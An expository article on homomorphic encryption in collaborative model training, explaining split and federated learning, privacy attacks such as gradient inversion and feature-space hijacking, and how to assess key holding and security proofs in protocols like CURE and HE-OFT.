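# Homomorphic encryption in collaborative model training: security guarantees, attacks and how to assess them

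## Collaborative training and homomorphic encryption: the background

Homomorphic encryption (HE) allows calculation on data without decrypting it. Operations on the encrypted values, or ciphertexts, produce an encryption of the corresponding result on the hidden values, and only the holder of the secret key can read that result. In machine learning, several organisations may want to train a model together without showing one another their records. They might be hospitals with different patients, or a bank and an online shop with customers in common. The organisations keep their raw data on their own systems, but training requires them to exchange many intermediate numbers. They can use HE to hide these numbers, which could otherwise reveal a great deal about the raw data.

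The security of such an arrangement depends partly on the encryption, and partly on which numbers the parties exchange, who can decrypt them, and what a party could gain by cheating. How the training works determines which numbers they exchange.

### One training step

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of adjustable numbers, the weights, adds a further adjustable number, the bias, and usually passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts these numbers in many small steps. In the forward pass, the network turns an input x (a medical scan, perhaps) into a prediction. A loss function ℓ compares the prediction with the correct answer, the label y, and returns a single number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The backward pass computes the gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight.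 Finally the update moves each weight a little way against its gradient:

θ ← θ − η · ∂ℓ/∂θ

Here θ stands for the weights and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. In practice, each step uses the average gradient over a batch of examples.

The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first, by the chain rule, and this is what makes training divisible. Cut the network in two, so that the first layers compute z = f(x) and the remaining layers compute the prediction g(z). The gradient for the first layers is then

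∂ℓ/∂θ_f = (∂ℓ/∂z) · (∂z/∂θ_f)

The second factor depends only on the first layers and their input, so whoever holds the first layers can finish the backward pass after receiving ∂ℓ/∂z, without seeing g. The value z is the activation map (papers often call it "smashed data"), and ∂ℓ/∂z is the intermediate gradient.

### Who computes what

Split learning divides a model between two parties. In the "vanilla" form, a client holds the data and the first layers, and sends the server the activation map and the labels. The server completes the forward pass, computes the loss, updates its own layers and returns the intermediate gradient. Labels can be as sensitive as inputs, since a label may be a diagnosis. U-shaped split learning therefore keeps the last few layers on the client too, leaving the server only the middle ones. The client sends the activation map, the server returns the output of the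 middle layers, the client computes the loss and sends back a gradient, and the server returns another. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, put the traffic at twice that of the vanilla form. They add that language models need the U shape more than most models do, because their labels are the input text shifted by one token, and sending them would reveal the text.

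With several clients, the original scheme has them take turns, each passing its updated first layers on to the next.

Vertical federated learning joins parties that hold different features of the same people or items. The party with the labels is the active party, and the others, which hold only features, are passive parties. They first identify the records they share, typically with a cryptographic protocol for private set intersection. In the training process that *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) describes, each passive party then runs its own small network on its features and sends the output to the active party. The active party combines the outputs, computes the loss, and returns to each party the gradient for that party's output. Split learning exchanges the same kinds of messages. Vertical federated learning most closely resembles it when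 the active party combines the outputs with its own trainable layers. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) distinguishes that case from a simpler one in which the active party applies a fixed function, as in logistic regression.

In ordinary federated learning, every client has a copy of the whole network and data on the same features for different people. In each round, the server picks some clients and sends them the current weights. Each of these clients trains for one or more steps on its own data and sends back its new weights or its accumulated gradient. The server then averages what it receives, often counting results from clients with more data more heavily.

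| Arrangement | Who holds the labels | Sent to the server or active party | Sent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla split learning | Client and server | Activation map, labels | Intermediate gradient |
| U-shaped split learning | Client | Activation map, gradient at the second cut | Output of the middle layers, intermediate gradient |
| Vertical federated learning | Active party | Outputs of the passive parties' networks | One intermediate gradient per passive party |
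| Ordinary federated learning | Each client, for its own data | Updated weights or gradients | Averaged model |

### What the messages give away in plaintext

For a long time people believed that gradients were safe to share. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, recovered training images pixel by pixel, and training text token by token, from gradients alone. Their attack, gradient inversion, is a search. The attacker knows the model's weights and has the gradient that a client computed on a private example (x*, y*). It starts from a random guess (x, y), computes the gradient that the guess would have produced, and keeps adjusting the guess to bring the two gradients together. In the general form that later attacks share, it looks for the x and y that minimise

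D(∇ℓ(x*, y*), ∇ℓ(x, y)) + λ · ω(x)

where D measures distance, ω penalises guesses that do not look like natural images, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

An attacker can sometimes recover the private input from the gradient without a search. Suppose the network begins with a fully connected layer, u = Wx + b, and the client computes its gradient on a single example. Row i of the gradient for W is (∂ℓ/∂u_i) · x, and the gradient for b_i is ∂ℓ/∂u_i. Dividing the first by the second, wherever the second is not zero, gives the private input x exactly. Labels are even easier to recover. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that gradients always expose the true label in classifiers with the standard cross-entropy loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to a class's score is the predicted probability of that class, minus one if the class is the correct one, so only the correct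 class has a negative derivative.

Researchers disagree about how well gradient inversion attacks work in real deployments. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, tested the main families of attack and found search-based attacks the most practical but their results disappointing. These attacks perform worse with larger batches, with higher image resolution, and when clients train for several steps before sending anything. Attacks in which the server tampers with the model do much better, though clients can easily detect the tampering. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, go further and judge reconstruction improbable for image classification and object detection in modern configurations, even at a batch size of one.

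The same researchers limit that conclusion. It assumes a server that follows the protocol and an attacker without a learned model of what the data look like, and it does not cover text or tables. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) records that attacks have meanwhile spread to large batches, updates collected over many rounds, and language models. A plaintext gradient may well be harmless in a given system, but nobody can guarantee that in general, and the uncertainty causes problems of its own. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that the local weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the project got no extension.

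Split learning is in a weaker position. The server receives a separate activation map for every example, with no averaging to blur it, and in return it supplies the very gradient that trains the client's layers. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, exploited both facts in an attack they named feature-space hijacking. The server needs no knowledge of the client's architecture or weights, only a public dataset of the same general kind as the client's: faces, if the client trains on faces. With it the server trains a pilot network p and an inverse network r, so that r(p(x)) ≈ x. A third network, the discriminator D, learns to tell the outputs of p from the client's activation maps. The server then throws away the agreed task and computes the client's gradient from a loss of its own,

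log(1 − D(f(x)))

which pushes the client's layers f towards outputs that D mistakes for outputs of p. After enough steps f and p map into the same space. The server applies r to the incoming activation maps and obtains close approximations of the private inputs. Handwritten digits took about 1,000 steps, photographs of celebrities about 3,000. Keeping the labels at home is no defence, because the server simply ignores the gradient that a U-shaped client sends and forges the one it returns.

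A client can detect the original attack by testing whether the model is learning its real task, because a hijacked model never does. Later versions are harder to detect. Liu and colleagues describe one, SplitSpy, that identifies the samples a client has planted as a test, returns genuine gradients for those, and uses the rest for the hijacking.

The server can also attack while following the protocol. *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023), by Zhu, Luo and colleagues, describes a server that does so by privately training an imitation of the client's layers, and a decoder for it, on auxiliary data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the server reconstructed inputs with a mean squared error below 0.025 even when the network was cut deep, at level 7. In the U-shaped form of split learning, it also inferred over 98% of the labels. The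 attack requires auxiliary data distributed much like the client's, but this limitation offers little reassurance when the data are faces or chest X-rays.

### How homomorphic encryption works

HE answers this problem by letting the server work on messages it cannot read. Like other public-key encryption, it has a public key, with which anyone can encrypt, and a secret key for decrypting. Huang, Samaraweera and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning*, define a scheme by four algorithms:

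- KeyGen(λ) → (pk, sk) generates the public key pk and the secret key sk. The security parameter λ sets how hard the scheme is to break.
- Enc(pk, m) → c encrypts a message m.
- Eval(f, c₁, …, cₙ) → c′ applies a function f to ciphertexts.
- Dec(sk, c′) → f(m₁, …, mₙ) recovers the result.

Many schemes also need evaluation keys, which are public keys that let a server multiply and rearrange ciphertexts but not decrypt them.

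The simpler schemes are additively homomorphic. The best known is Paillier's, from *Public-Key Cryptosystems Based on Composite Degree Residuosity Classes*. Multiplying two Paillier ciphertexts gives an encryption of the sum of their messages, and raising a ciphertext to the power k gives an encryption of k times its message. A server can use these operations to average the updates of federated clients, or to run one layer whose weights it knows. But it cannot use them to multiply two encrypted numbers, which it must do when both the weights and the activations are secret, or when it evaluates a nonlinear function on ciphertexts.

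CKKS, the scheme most used for training, can do both. Its name comes from the initials of its inventors, and Cheon, Kim and colleagues, in *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers*, designed it for real numbers and tolerable error. A CKKS ciphertext is a pair (b, a) of polynomials whose coefficients wrap around at a large number q, the modulus. It encrypts m under the secret key s if

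b + a · s = m + e (mod q)

The term e is the noise, a small random error. Without it, an attacker could find s by solving linear equations built from a few ciphertexts of known messages. The noise turns this into the ring learning with errors problem, which Huang and colleagues class as resistant to quantum computers. Paillier's scheme relies on the difficulty of factoring and is not quantum-resistant. Other HE schemes remove the noise at decryption, but CKKS leaves it in and treats it as one more rounding error, so decryption returns m + e rather than m.

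Packing stores many numbers in one ciphertext. With polynomials of degree N, a ciphertext has up to N/2 slots, each holding one number, so N = 65,536 gives room for up to 32,768 numbers. Additions and multiplications act on all slots at once. A rotation shifts the numbers to other slots, which lets the server add up numbers from different slots.

A CKKS ciphertext supports only a limited number of successive multiplications. CKKS stores a real number as an integer by multiplying it by a scaling factor Δ, so a product carries Δ twice. The server removes the extra factor by rescaling, which divides the ciphertext and shrinks its modulus. Each rescaling uses up one level, and a ciphertext with no levels left supports no more multiplications. Bootstrapping restores levels without decrypting, but it takes time. In one configuration from *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model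 Decoding* (2026), a bootstrap takes 368.4 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100 processor and leaves 13 usable levels. Bootstrapping is getting faster. *TUTTI* (Köstler and Guimarães, 2026) refreshes 4,096 numbers in 46 to 83 milliseconds on 192 processor threads, though it restores only one to nine levels.

The server can avoid bootstrapping by returning the exhausted ciphertext to the client, who decrypts it and encrypts it afresh. This takes less computation, but it affects security because the client decrypts intermediate values at the server's request.

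### A weighted sum, and an offset

Averaging client updates is a weighted sum, and so is most of the computation in a neural network layer. A toy version of CKKS, with single integers in place of polynomials, shows how a server can compute a weighted sum without seeing the data. The example uses a modulus of 1000, a secret key s = 7 and a scaling factor of 10. These numbers provide no security, and for simplicity the client encrypts with s itself.

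The client scales 5 and 4 to 50 and 40 before encrypting them. For 50, it draws a = 123 and an error of +1, and computes b = 50 + 1 − 123 · 7 = −810, which wraps around to 190. For 40, it draws a = 456 and an error of −1, and computes b = 40 − 1 − 456 · 7 = −3153, which wraps around to 847. The server receives (190, 123) and (847, 456).

The server's weights are 2 and 3. It computes

2 · (190, 123) + 3 · (847, 456) = (2921, 1614) = (921, 614) (mod 1000)

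and sends the pair back. The client computes 921 + 614 · 7 = 5219, which wraps to 219, and divides by 10 to get 21.9. The exact answer is 2 · 5 + 3 · 4 = 22. The missing 0.1 is the noise.

Now suppose the server adds 100 to the first component before replying. The pair becomes (21, 614). The client computes 21 + 614 · 7 = 4319, which wraps to 319, and reads this as 31.9.

This reply looks normal because the ciphertext has the proper form, the error is as small as it was before, and 31.9 is a reasonable number. The server needed no key to make the change, and it still doesn't know the client's numbers, only that the client's answer is now ten too high.

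This property, called malleability, lets anyone turn a ciphertext into a valid encryption of a related value without reading it. In ordinary encrypted messaging it would count as a flaw, and the usual remedy is a tag that lets the receiver reject any ciphertext that was changed in transit. HE cannot use that remedy as it stands, because the honest weighted sum is also a changed ciphertext. The UN (2023), in its handbook on privacy-preserving computation, mentions a signature by the sender as protection against someone who intercepts a ciphertext. This does not protect against the server, whose job is to produce new ciphertexts that the client has never signed. A dishonest server can also do something cruder, such as leave out some of the ciphertexts or count one of them twice, as *TimeCrypt* (2018) points out for encrypted databases.

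### What the encryption promises, and against whom

In papers on HE, a "secure" scheme is usually one that satisfies indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack (IND-CPA). This property is defined by a game between a challenger and an adversary.

1. The challenger runs KeyGen and gives the adversary the public key and any evaluation keys.
2. The adversary encrypts whatever it likes, then names two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
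3. The challenger secretly picks a bit t at random and returns an encryption of m_t.
4. The adversary goes on encrypting and computing for as long as it can afford to, and then guesses t.

A scheme is IND-CPA secure if no efficient adversary guesses right with probability noticeably above one half, meaning that the gap shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ. This rules out any scheme that always encrypts a message the same way, since the adversary could encrypt m₀ and compare the ciphertexts. This is why the client in the toy example drew a fresh value of a each time.

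The challenger in this game never decrypts anything, so altering ciphertexts doesn't help the adversary, and a completely malleable scheme can be IND-CPA secure. No HE scheme would be secure if the adversary could request decryptions of everything except the challenge ciphertext, because it could add 1 to the encrypted value, request the decryption of the result, and subtract 1. IND-CPA-D is an intermediate notion in which the adversary also sees the decrypted results of honest computations. The IND-CPA game also assumes that the adversary doesn't have the secret key. The UN handbook warns that when several parties contribute encrypted inputs, the scheme need not protect those inputs from whoever owns the key.

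A protocol's security also depends on a second assumption, about how the adversary behaves. A semi-honest (or "honest-but-curious") adversary follows the protocol exactly but keeps everything it sees and infers what it can. A malicious adversary may depart from the protocol in any way. Gradient inversion by a watching server and the passive attack with an imitation client are semi-honest attacks, whereas feature-space hijacking and the offset of ten are malicious. According to the UN handbook, most HE-based protocols have security proofs only for the semi-honest case. Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi (2023), in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, accept that this may be reasonable among trusted institutions that cooperate on their own data, or where encryption serves mainly to satisfy a regulator. But they object that an outsider can break into a trusted server, and the institutions'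 agreements don't bind the intruder. This seems right, and it means that assuming a semi-honest server partly involves assuming that the server can keep intruders out.

Three goals are easy to confuse here. Confidentiality means that no party learns more about another's data than the protocol intends. Correctness means that the output is the agreed function of the agreed inputs. Good model behaviour means that the learned model does its task accurately and contains no planted faults. IND-CPA concerns only confidentiality. The offset of ten destroyed correctness without affecting confidentiality.

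A client can also corrupt the model while every computation is correct. It may supply mislabelled examples, or examples with a hidden pattern that plants a backdoor, which makes the finished model give inputs with that pattern a label the attacker chose. Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, note that a split-learning server has trouble detecting this because it never sees the raw data. If the activation maps are encrypted, the server has even less information to work with.

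The first two goals are not independent either if the server is malicious. Viand and colleagues describe attacks in which the server sends a client ciphertexts that decrypt properly under some secret keys and fail under others, then watches how the client reacts. Each reaction reveals a little about the key. Researchers have built practical attacks of this kind against all the major HE schemes, and a server that recovers the key can read everything the client has encrypted under it.

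## Listing who holds each key and what each party sees

What a protocol protects depends on who can decrypt which message, so an assessment starts by listing the messages in a table, one per row. Each row gives the sender and receiver, whether the message is encrypted, whose secret key decrypts it, and who sees the value.

Some rows are easy to forget. One is for whoever generates the keys and hands them out. Another is for messages sent in plaintext because they look harmless, such as the size of a dataset. A third is for values the parties may exchange after training, when they use the model.

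The last column takes the most care, because the party that receives a ciphertext is often not the one that reads it. It helps to make two lists for each ciphertext, one of the parties that hold a copy and one of the parties that hold the key. A party on both lists can read the value alone. If no party is on both, the value stays secret only as long as no party from one list cooperates with a party from the other, an assumption that papers call non-collusion.

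In the tables below, a dagger (†) marks each row in which a party decrypts a value that another party computed, or receives such a value after someone else decrypts it. The party that sees the decrypted value may learn something about the other party's data or model, and has to trust that the ciphertext contains what the protocol prescribes. The client in the toy example was in this position and could not tell that the server had added ten.

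### CURE: the server trains weights it cannot read

In most split learning, the client holds the data and the first layers. *CURE* (Kanpak, Shabbir and colleagues, 2026) reverses this for one client and one server. The server stores the samples and computes the first layers, while the client keeps the labels and the last layers. This is meant for a client that wants to outsource storage of a large dataset, such as genomes, without revealing which people have the condition under study. CURE uses CKKS to encrypt the server's weights, whereas earlier work mostly combined HE with U-shaped split learning and encrypted the client's activation maps.

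The client generates the key pair, draws random starting weights for its own layers, and sends the server the public key. The server draws starting weights for its layers in plaintext, then encrypts them under the client's public key. If the samples are secret too, the client encrypts them and uploads them at this stage. Training then repeats four steps for each batch:

1. The server runs its layers on the batch, using the encrypted weights, and sends the encrypted output z to the client.
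2. The client decrypts z, runs the remaining layers in plaintext, and uses its labels to compute the loss ℓ.
3. The client updates its own layers in plaintext. It also computes ∂ℓ/∂z, encrypts it, and sends it to the server.
4. The server combines this encrypted gradient with the activations it stored in step 1. This gives it encrypted gradients for its own weights, and it updates the weights under encryption.

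| Message | From | To | Encrypted | Key that opens it | Who sees the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public key and evaluation keys | Client | Server | No | – | Both |
| Samples, if secret | Client | Server | Yes | Client's | Client |
| Samples, if not secret | Client | Server | No | – | Both |
| Output z of the server's layers | Server | Client | Yes | Client's | Client † |
| Gradient ∂ℓ/∂z | Client | Server | Yes | Client's | Client |

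CURE's setup algorithm mentions only the public key, but the server also needs evaluation keys to multiply and rotate ciphertexts.

The table has no rows for decryptions during the server's computation because the server doesn't need any. It replaces activation functions with polynomials, which it can evaluate on ciphertexts, and refreshes exhausted ciphertexts by bootstrapping. If the server instead sends exhausted ciphertexts back to the client to be refreshed, the table needs a separate row for each refresh, marked with a dagger.

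A paper's notation can mislead readers about what a row contains. CURE's algorithm uses the symbol for the gradient of the server's weights to denote the returned gradient, which is identified as ∂ℓ/∂z only in the accompanying text. The client would need the inputs to the server's layers to compute the weight gradients itself, and no message in the table delivers them.

What the client decrypts also depends on how the server packs its numbers. Suppose one output of a layer is v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + v₃w₃ + v₄w₄. In one of CURE's layouts, the server returns v₁w₁ + v₃w₃ in one slot and v₂w₂ + v₄w₄ in another, and the client decrypts and adds them. This saves the server some work, but the client sees the two partial sums as well as the layer's output. That is harmless in CURE, because the client owns the data and holds the key to the weights anyway, but it would leak information in a protocol meant to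 hide the server's model from the client.

It is unclear whether the server in CURE sees any trained parameters. Kanpak, Shabbir and colleagues write that CURE encrypts all of the server's parameters, but they also describe the server adding a plaintext-encoded bias and multiplying by convolution weights that it has encoded as plaintext masks. Every update subtracts a value computed from an encrypted gradient, which turns even a plaintext parameter into a ciphertext. A parameter that is still in plaintext after the first update has therefore either never been trained or been decrypted in a step the algorithm doesn't list. The description may be imprecise. The code is public, and an assessor should check it before accepting that the server sees no trained parameters.

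If everything the algorithm lists as encrypted is in fact encrypted, CURE hides the labels and the trained weights from a semi-honest server. It also hides the samples if the client encrypts them, but if the server stores them in plaintext, CURE protects only the labels in the dataset. Because the server drew the starting weights, it can then compute z for the first batch by itself. It learns nothing about the labels from this, because they first affect its weights through the encrypted gradient.

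Kanpak, Shabbir and colleagues justify leaving genomes in plaintext by arguing that they generally don't reveal whether someone has the condition. This claim about genetics would not satisfy everyone, since a genome can identify the person it came from.

CURE offers no protection against the client, which sees z for every batch. Kanpak, Shabbir and colleagues assume an honest client because it owns both the samples and the labels. They leave malicious servers to future work and don't cover attacks by people who use the finished model. They suggest multiparty HE for several clients, because the design doesn't extend directly to that case. Clients sharing one key could read each other's messages.

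### Vertical federated learning: a third party decrypts

When a bank and an online shop train a model on data about the same customers, it is less obvious who should hold the private key. If the bank held it, the bank could decrypt whatever the shop computed for each customer. One long-standing solution is to give the key to a third party that has no data of its own. In *Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data via entity resolution* (2017), a coordinator, C, generates the key pair and gives companies A and B only the public key.

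Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Machine Learning*, worked out the messages for linear regression, where the algebra is simple enough to follow by hand. In their example company B has the labels. For each customer i, A's features and weights contribute uᴬᵢ to the prediction, and B's contribute uᴮᵢ. The error is

dᵢ = uᴬᵢ + uᴮᵢ − yᵢ

and the gradient for A's weights is, up to a term that keeps the weights small,

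gᴬ = Σᵢ dᵢ · xᴬᵢ

A knows its own features xᴬᵢ but must not learn the errors dᵢ. So A encrypts each uᴬᵢ under C's public key and sends the ciphertext to B. B adds uᴮᵢ − yᵢ to it to get Enc(dᵢ), which it returns to A. A multiplies each Enc(dᵢ) by xᴬᵢ and adds up the results to get Enc(gᴬ). A never multiplies two ciphertexts, so additively homomorphic encryption such as Paillier's is enough.

A now has an encrypted gradient that it can't decrypt. If it sent Enc(gᴬ) to C for decryption, C would learn the gradient. A therefore adds a random mask Rᴬ under encryption, C decrypts gᴬ + Rᴬ and returns it, and A subtracts Rᴬ. B does the same for its own weights. The mask must be random over the whole range of values the encryption can hold. Otherwise, C can still roughly estimate the gradient from the sum.

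*Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes the same protocol for any number of parties, each with its own neural network. Each passive party encrypts its network's output Hᵢ for every sample in the batch, and the active party returns an encrypted ∂ℓ/∂Hᵢ for each sample. The passive party computes ∂Hᵢ/∂θ in plaintext, multiplies it by the encrypted ∂ℓ/∂Hᵢ, averages over the batch, adds a mask and asks the third party to decrypt the result. According to the paper, this setting matches real-world projects such as FATE.

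| Message | From | To | Encrypted | Key that opens it | Who sees the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public key | Third party | All parties | No | – | All |
| Output for each sample | Passive party | Active party | Yes | Third party's | Sender only |
| Gradient for each sample's output | Active party | Passive party | Yes | Third party's | Nobody |
| Batch gradient plus mask | Each party | Third party | Yes | Third party's | Third party, masked † |
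| Decrypted gradient plus mask | Third party | The party that asked | No, but masked | – | That party, after unmasking † |
| Loss (Yang and colleagues) | Active party | Third party | Yes, without a mask | Third party's | Third party †, then the other parties † |

In the third row, ∂ℓ/∂Hᵢ involves exponentials for most classifiers, and an additively homomorphic scheme can't compute these from encrypted outputs. Yang and colleagues mention schemes for logistic regression that replace the function with a Taylor approximation, which requires only sums and products. The general algorithm of Liu, Zou and colleagues has the active party compute and send the value but doesn't specify how. An assessor of a real system has to find out how the value is computed, because an implementer who doesn't approximate may decrypt the outputs at this point. The table should include any such decryption.

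The survey *Vertical Federated Learning* (2023) gives the coordinator protocol in seven steps. In one, party A calculates the loss from B's encrypted output "and encrypts it", although a loss calculated from a ciphertext is already encrypted. The phrase is probably just redundant, but in a protocol under review, similar wording could mean that A had the loss in plaintext first.

The last row contradicts Yang and colleagues' claim that the protocol reveals nothing to C because C learns only masked gradients. In their own list of steps, C also decrypts the unmasked loss. This is only one number per step, but an accurate security claim would include it.

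During training, the protocol hides each party's features, per-sample outputs and weights from the other parties, and hides the labels from everyone but the active party. It also hides all of these from the third party, apart from what the loss reveals. But each party sees its own batch gradient, which depends on the labels.

All this assumes that C, the third party, doesn't collude with A or B. A holds Enc(dᵢ) for every customer and C holds the key, so together they can read dᵢ, subtract uᴬᵢ, and obtain uᴮᵢ − yᵢ. B and C together can read uᴬᵢ in the same way. Yang and colleagues consider a trusted C reasonable, and suggest that a government authority or a protected area inside a processor, such as Intel's SGX, could play this role.

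The protocol also assumes that A and B are semi-honest. Yang and colleagues describe how A could cheat by setting all its inputs to zero except one feature of one customer. A's gradient then contains only that customer's error, which A can extract by dividing by the feature's value. Yang and colleagues expect B to notice the distorted results and stop the training, but they don't test this.

The list needs separate rows for prediction. After training, each company has only the weights for its own features, so neither can make a prediction alone. In Yang and colleagues' procedure, A and B send uᴬᵢ and uᴮᵢ unencrypted to a party that adds them. That party sees, for each customer, the kind of value that the companies encrypted throughout training.

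Other vertical designs give the decryption key to a different party. *Secure Federated XGBoost with CUDA-accelerated Homomorphic Encryption via NVIDIA FLARE* (2025) describes a system for training decision trees in which the active party holds it. The active party encrypts one gradient per sample and sends the ciphertexts to the passive parties. Each passive party adds them up according to how its own feature values are distributed, and returns the encrypted sums. The active party decrypts the sums to decide how to grow the tree. This hides the labels from the passive parties without a third party, but the active party sees sums that depend on the passive parties' features, so this row needs a dagger.

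*VAFL* (2026) takes the opposite course and gives a trusted agent more work. Paillier's scheme can't multiply two encrypted matrices M and P. The party that holds them adds random masks R and S, and the agent decrypts M + R and P + S. Multiplying these gives

(M + R)(P + S) = MP + MS + RP + RS

The party knows R and S, so it can remove the last three terms under encryption, leaving Enc(MP). The agent must therefore decrypt two more values for each multiplication, and its honesty matters for both the correctness and the secrecy of the product.

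### Federated averaging: every client has the key

In ordinary federated learning, the server only has to average what the clients send, and only the clients need the result. The simplest encrypted version therefore gives all clients the same secret key. *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (Saengtong, Sinthong and Rattanavipanon, 2026) describes such a system, pFedCKKS, for groups of roughly 2 to 100 organisations. Each client also trains a personal model that it does not share, but the exchange with the server is federated averaging under CKKS.

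A leader, who may be one of the clients or a trusted outsider, generates the keys. The leader sends all of them to every client, and only the public key and evaluation key to the server. The server picks the first global model, encrypts it and sends it out. Each client decrypts it, trains on its own data, encrypts the updated weights wᵢ, and returns them with its number of samples nᵢ in plaintext. The server computes

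Enc(w) = Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) · Enc(wᵢ)

where n is the total number of samples, and sends the result to the clients for the next round. Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa (2026), in *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*, describe nearly the same protocol with one optional addition, in which the clients send the decrypted average to the server.

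| Message | From | To | Encrypted | Key that opens it | Who sees the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared secret key | Leader | Clients | In transit only | – | Every client |
| Public and evaluation keys | Leader | Clients, server | No | – | Everyone |
| First global model | Server | Clients | Yes | Clients' shared key | Server, clients † |
| Updated weights | Each client | Server | Yes | Clients' shared key | Sender only, unless another client gets the ciphertext |
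| Number of samples | Each client | Server | No | – | Server |
| Average | Server | Clients | Yes | Clients' shared key | All clients † |
| Decrypted average (optional) | Clients | Server | No | – | Server † |

The encryption hides the clients' updates from a semi-honest server. It also hides the global model after the first round, unless the clients send the decrypted average back. According to Saengtong and colleagues, the server still learns who takes part in each round, how many samples each client has, the size of the model and the encryption parameters. When hospitals train a model together, even the number of patients with a rare disease could be sensitive.

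The clients have much less protection from one another. The server holds a copy of every encrypted update and every client holds the key, so the server and any single client can together read everyone's updates. A client could also record the others' messages and decrypt them, so Morona-Mínguez and colleagues require a private channel between each client and the server. Saengtong and colleagues assume that the clients, as organisations subject to privacy regulation, are honest and don't collude with the server. But with 100 clients the secret key is in 100 places, and an intruder who has broken into the server can get the key from the least secure client.

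With only two clients, encryption can't hide one client's update from the other if they know both sample counts. Each client knows the average and its own weights, so it can solve for the other's weights.

*SenseCrypt* (2025) proposes moving the secret key from the clients to a separate decryption server. The clients then only encrypt, and they receive the averaged model in plaintext. No client can read another's update, even with the aggregation server's help. But the decryption server sees the average, so this row also gets a dagger, and if it colludes with the aggregation server, the two can read every update. According to *SenseCrypt*, such a third party is "frequently implied but rarely explicitly defined" in encrypted federated learning. If a paper doesn't say who holds the secret key, an assessor can't fill in the last two columns. Another option is threshold HE, in which several clients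 must cooperate to decrypt.

Letting the server see the average is partly a matter of habit. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues explain that secure aggregation was first developed for wireless sensor networks, where a central station collected a total and the sensors got nothing back. Hospitals that train a model together need the average themselves, and the server doesn't need to see it during training. Sending it to the server reveals the model and also gives the server decrypted results to compare with its ciphertexts. IND-CPA doesn't cover this situation, and with CKKS it can put the key at risk.

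### HE-OFT: nobody decrypts the shared model

In the averaging protocols above, every client receives the global model. In *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026), a method for fine-tuning a pretrained network, nobody receives the trained part that the clients share. All clients start from the same public network. Each client trains in plaintext on its own data, fitting a small add-on that it keeps and a final linear layer called the head. It then encrypts the change in its head and its number of examples of each class, and uploads them once. The clients hold shares of the secret key, and only a set number of them together, a quorum, can decrypt. The server averages the uploads, giving clients with more examples of a class more influence on that class, and obtains a shared head that stays encrypted. To classify an input, a client runs the public network, encrypts the resulting features and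 sends them to the server, which applies the head and finds the highest-scoring class under encryption. A quorum converts the encrypted label to that client's own key, and only that client reads it (†). The quorum decrypts only one other value (†), an index that determines whether the clients use their add-ons. HE-OFT hides the uploads, the head, the class counts and the queries from a semi-honest server, even one colluding with clients, as long as they are too few to form a quorum. It doesn't hide each client's total number of samples, and a client can still learn about the head by requesting many labels, so HE-OFT limits the number of queries. The guarantee doesn't cover a malicious server. The quorum can't distinguish an encrypted label from an encrypted row of the head, so such a server could submit the head for conversion, and honest clients would help to reveal it.

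## Reading the security proof

A table of messages shows which values a party can decrypt, but it takes a proof to establish that the messages a party holds but can't read reveal nothing to it. Most proofs in this field work by simulation, which Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, calls one of the most fundamental notions in cryptography. Lindell warns that newcomers often find such proofs difficult to write, and they are also easy to misread.

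A party's view of a run consists of its input, its random choices and the messages it received. The security proof describes a simulator, a program that must produce a fake view from only the party's input and permitted output. If no efficient test can tell the fake view from the real one, the real view reveals nothing beyond the permitted output.

If a server could extract a patient's diagnosis from the real messages, the same method would fail on the simulated messages, because the simulator never had the diagnosis. The server could then use that method to tell real messages from simulated ones, which the proof rules out.

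The permitted output comes from the ideal functionality, an imagined trusted party that collects everyone's inputs, does the computation and gives each party its result. The proof does not guarantee that this result is harmless. For example, if two hospitals receive the average of their weights, each can work out the other's weights. A protocol that computes this average could still have a valid simulation proof, because the ideal functionality outputs the average too. It therefore makes sense to read the functionality before the proof.

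### CURE's functionality and simulator

In CURE, the server trains the first layers with weights encrypted under the client's key, while the client keeps the labels and the last layers. Kanpak, Shabbir and colleagues define a functionality with four steps:

1. It receives a description of the server's layers from the server, and of the client's layers from the client.
2. It receives the labels from the client, and the samples from the client or the server, depending on the configuration.
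3. It draws random starting weights for both sets of layers.
4. In each epoch (one pass over the training data), it computes the output of the server's layers, updates the weights, and sends the output to the client.

The server receives nothing. The theorem is that CURE "realizes" this functionality against a semi-honest server if the HE scheme is IND-CPA secure. This means such a server learns no more from CURE than it would from the trusted party.

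The simulator has only the public key and the server's own inputs, which are the description of its layers and, in one configuration, the plaintext samples. It outputs encryptions of random values in place of the encrypted gradients and weights, and in place of the samples if the client encrypts those. It doesn't need the labels to do this. If the server can't tell these ciphertexts from the real ones, it can't be learning anything about the labels from the real ones.

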